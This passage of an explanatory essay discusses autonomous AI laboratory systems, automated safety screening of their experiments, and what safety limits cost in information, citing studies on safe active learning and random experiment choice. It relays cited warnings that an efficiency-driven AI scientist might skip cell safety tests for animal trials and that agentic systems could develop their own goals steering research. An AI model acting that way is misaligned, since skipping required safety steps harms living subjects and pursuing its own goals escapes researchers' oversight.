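Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Science*, survey current laboratory systems and find that they fall mostly into two groups. Some reason about science and propose experiments that people carry out. Others, such as A-Lab, use robots to run long series of experiments, but within narrow tasks and fixed procedures. In practice, a human operator or a short list of permitted actions limits what these systems can do.

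Both limits would weaken if the field moved in the direction Zhuang and colleagues recommend. They want systems that repeatedly form, test and revise hypotheses, safely and with minimal human intervention. They describe these systems as operating under explicit safety constraints, so the constraints would have to replace much of what people do now.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes automated replacements. When an AI agent sent a genetic sequence to a remotely operated laboratory, an independent AI system would screen it before anyone made it. Another would act as an ethics board and cancel a protocol that lacked proper consent or failed to minimize harm. The paper warns that an AI scientist optimizing for efficiency might skip safety tests on cells and go straight to living animals.

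Google's *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), which describes an AI research assistant, calls for safeguards against unethical requests and dangerous knowledge. It also warns that, in the longer term, agentic systems could develop their own goals that influence the direction of research. These are mostly plans and warnings, and there seems to be little public data on how many proposed experiments such safeguards block, how many hazards they miss, or how often people overrule the software.

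### What restraint costs

A limit can lower the best available score but never raise it. This matters less if gentler experiments can provide the same information. In the charged-particle example, eleven readings at a field of 3 give about as much information as one at a field of 10, and many laboratories would have little trouble taking the ten extra readings.

Choosing measurements carefully still helps when the choice is limited to safe ones. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, trained a neural network on simulated problems to pick informative and safe measurements. They tested it on mathematical functions and existing data, including engine measurements. More than 95% of its choices were safe in every task, and they produced more accurate models than random choices among settings that appeared safe. The network has no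 formal safety guarantee, and a 5% risk per measurement would be far too high for many real experiments.

In tests without safety limits, the network's choices led to a prediction error of 0.14 on a sine curve, compared with 0.33 for random choices. On a set of airline data, both led to an error of 0.41.

Some simulations suggest that choosing experiments at random can be better than choosing them based on theory. In *Against Theory-Motivated Experimentation in Science* (2022), Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who ran experiments, built theories and learned from one another. Some chose experiments to confirm their theories, some to refute them, and some to settle disagreements between theories. Those who chose at random ended up with the most informative and predictive theories. The theory-driven scientists explained their own data well but misrepresented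 the world, because they collected less varied and less representative data.

If this held for real laboratories, giving up the highest-scoring experiments might do little harm to the results and could even improve them. This fits the wall example, where the selector's confidence in a wrong model kept it from finding the mistake. But choosing experiments to settle disagreements is only roughly equivalent to using EIG, and the simulated scientists were not ideal Bayesian reasoners. And in the tests by Igoe and colleagues, choosing by EIG beat random choice.

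The simulation also treated experiments as harmless, so it can't show how much information a safety limit would sacrifice. Random choice will eventually pick any hazardous experiment left on the list, so it isn't a form of restraint either. A useful test would compare choosing freely with choosing within a safe set that excludes some of the most informative experiments.

This drawback is greatest when no gentler experiment can answer the question. A weak test of the climate's response to reflective particles would take far too long to be practical, so a limit on strength would leave that question open.
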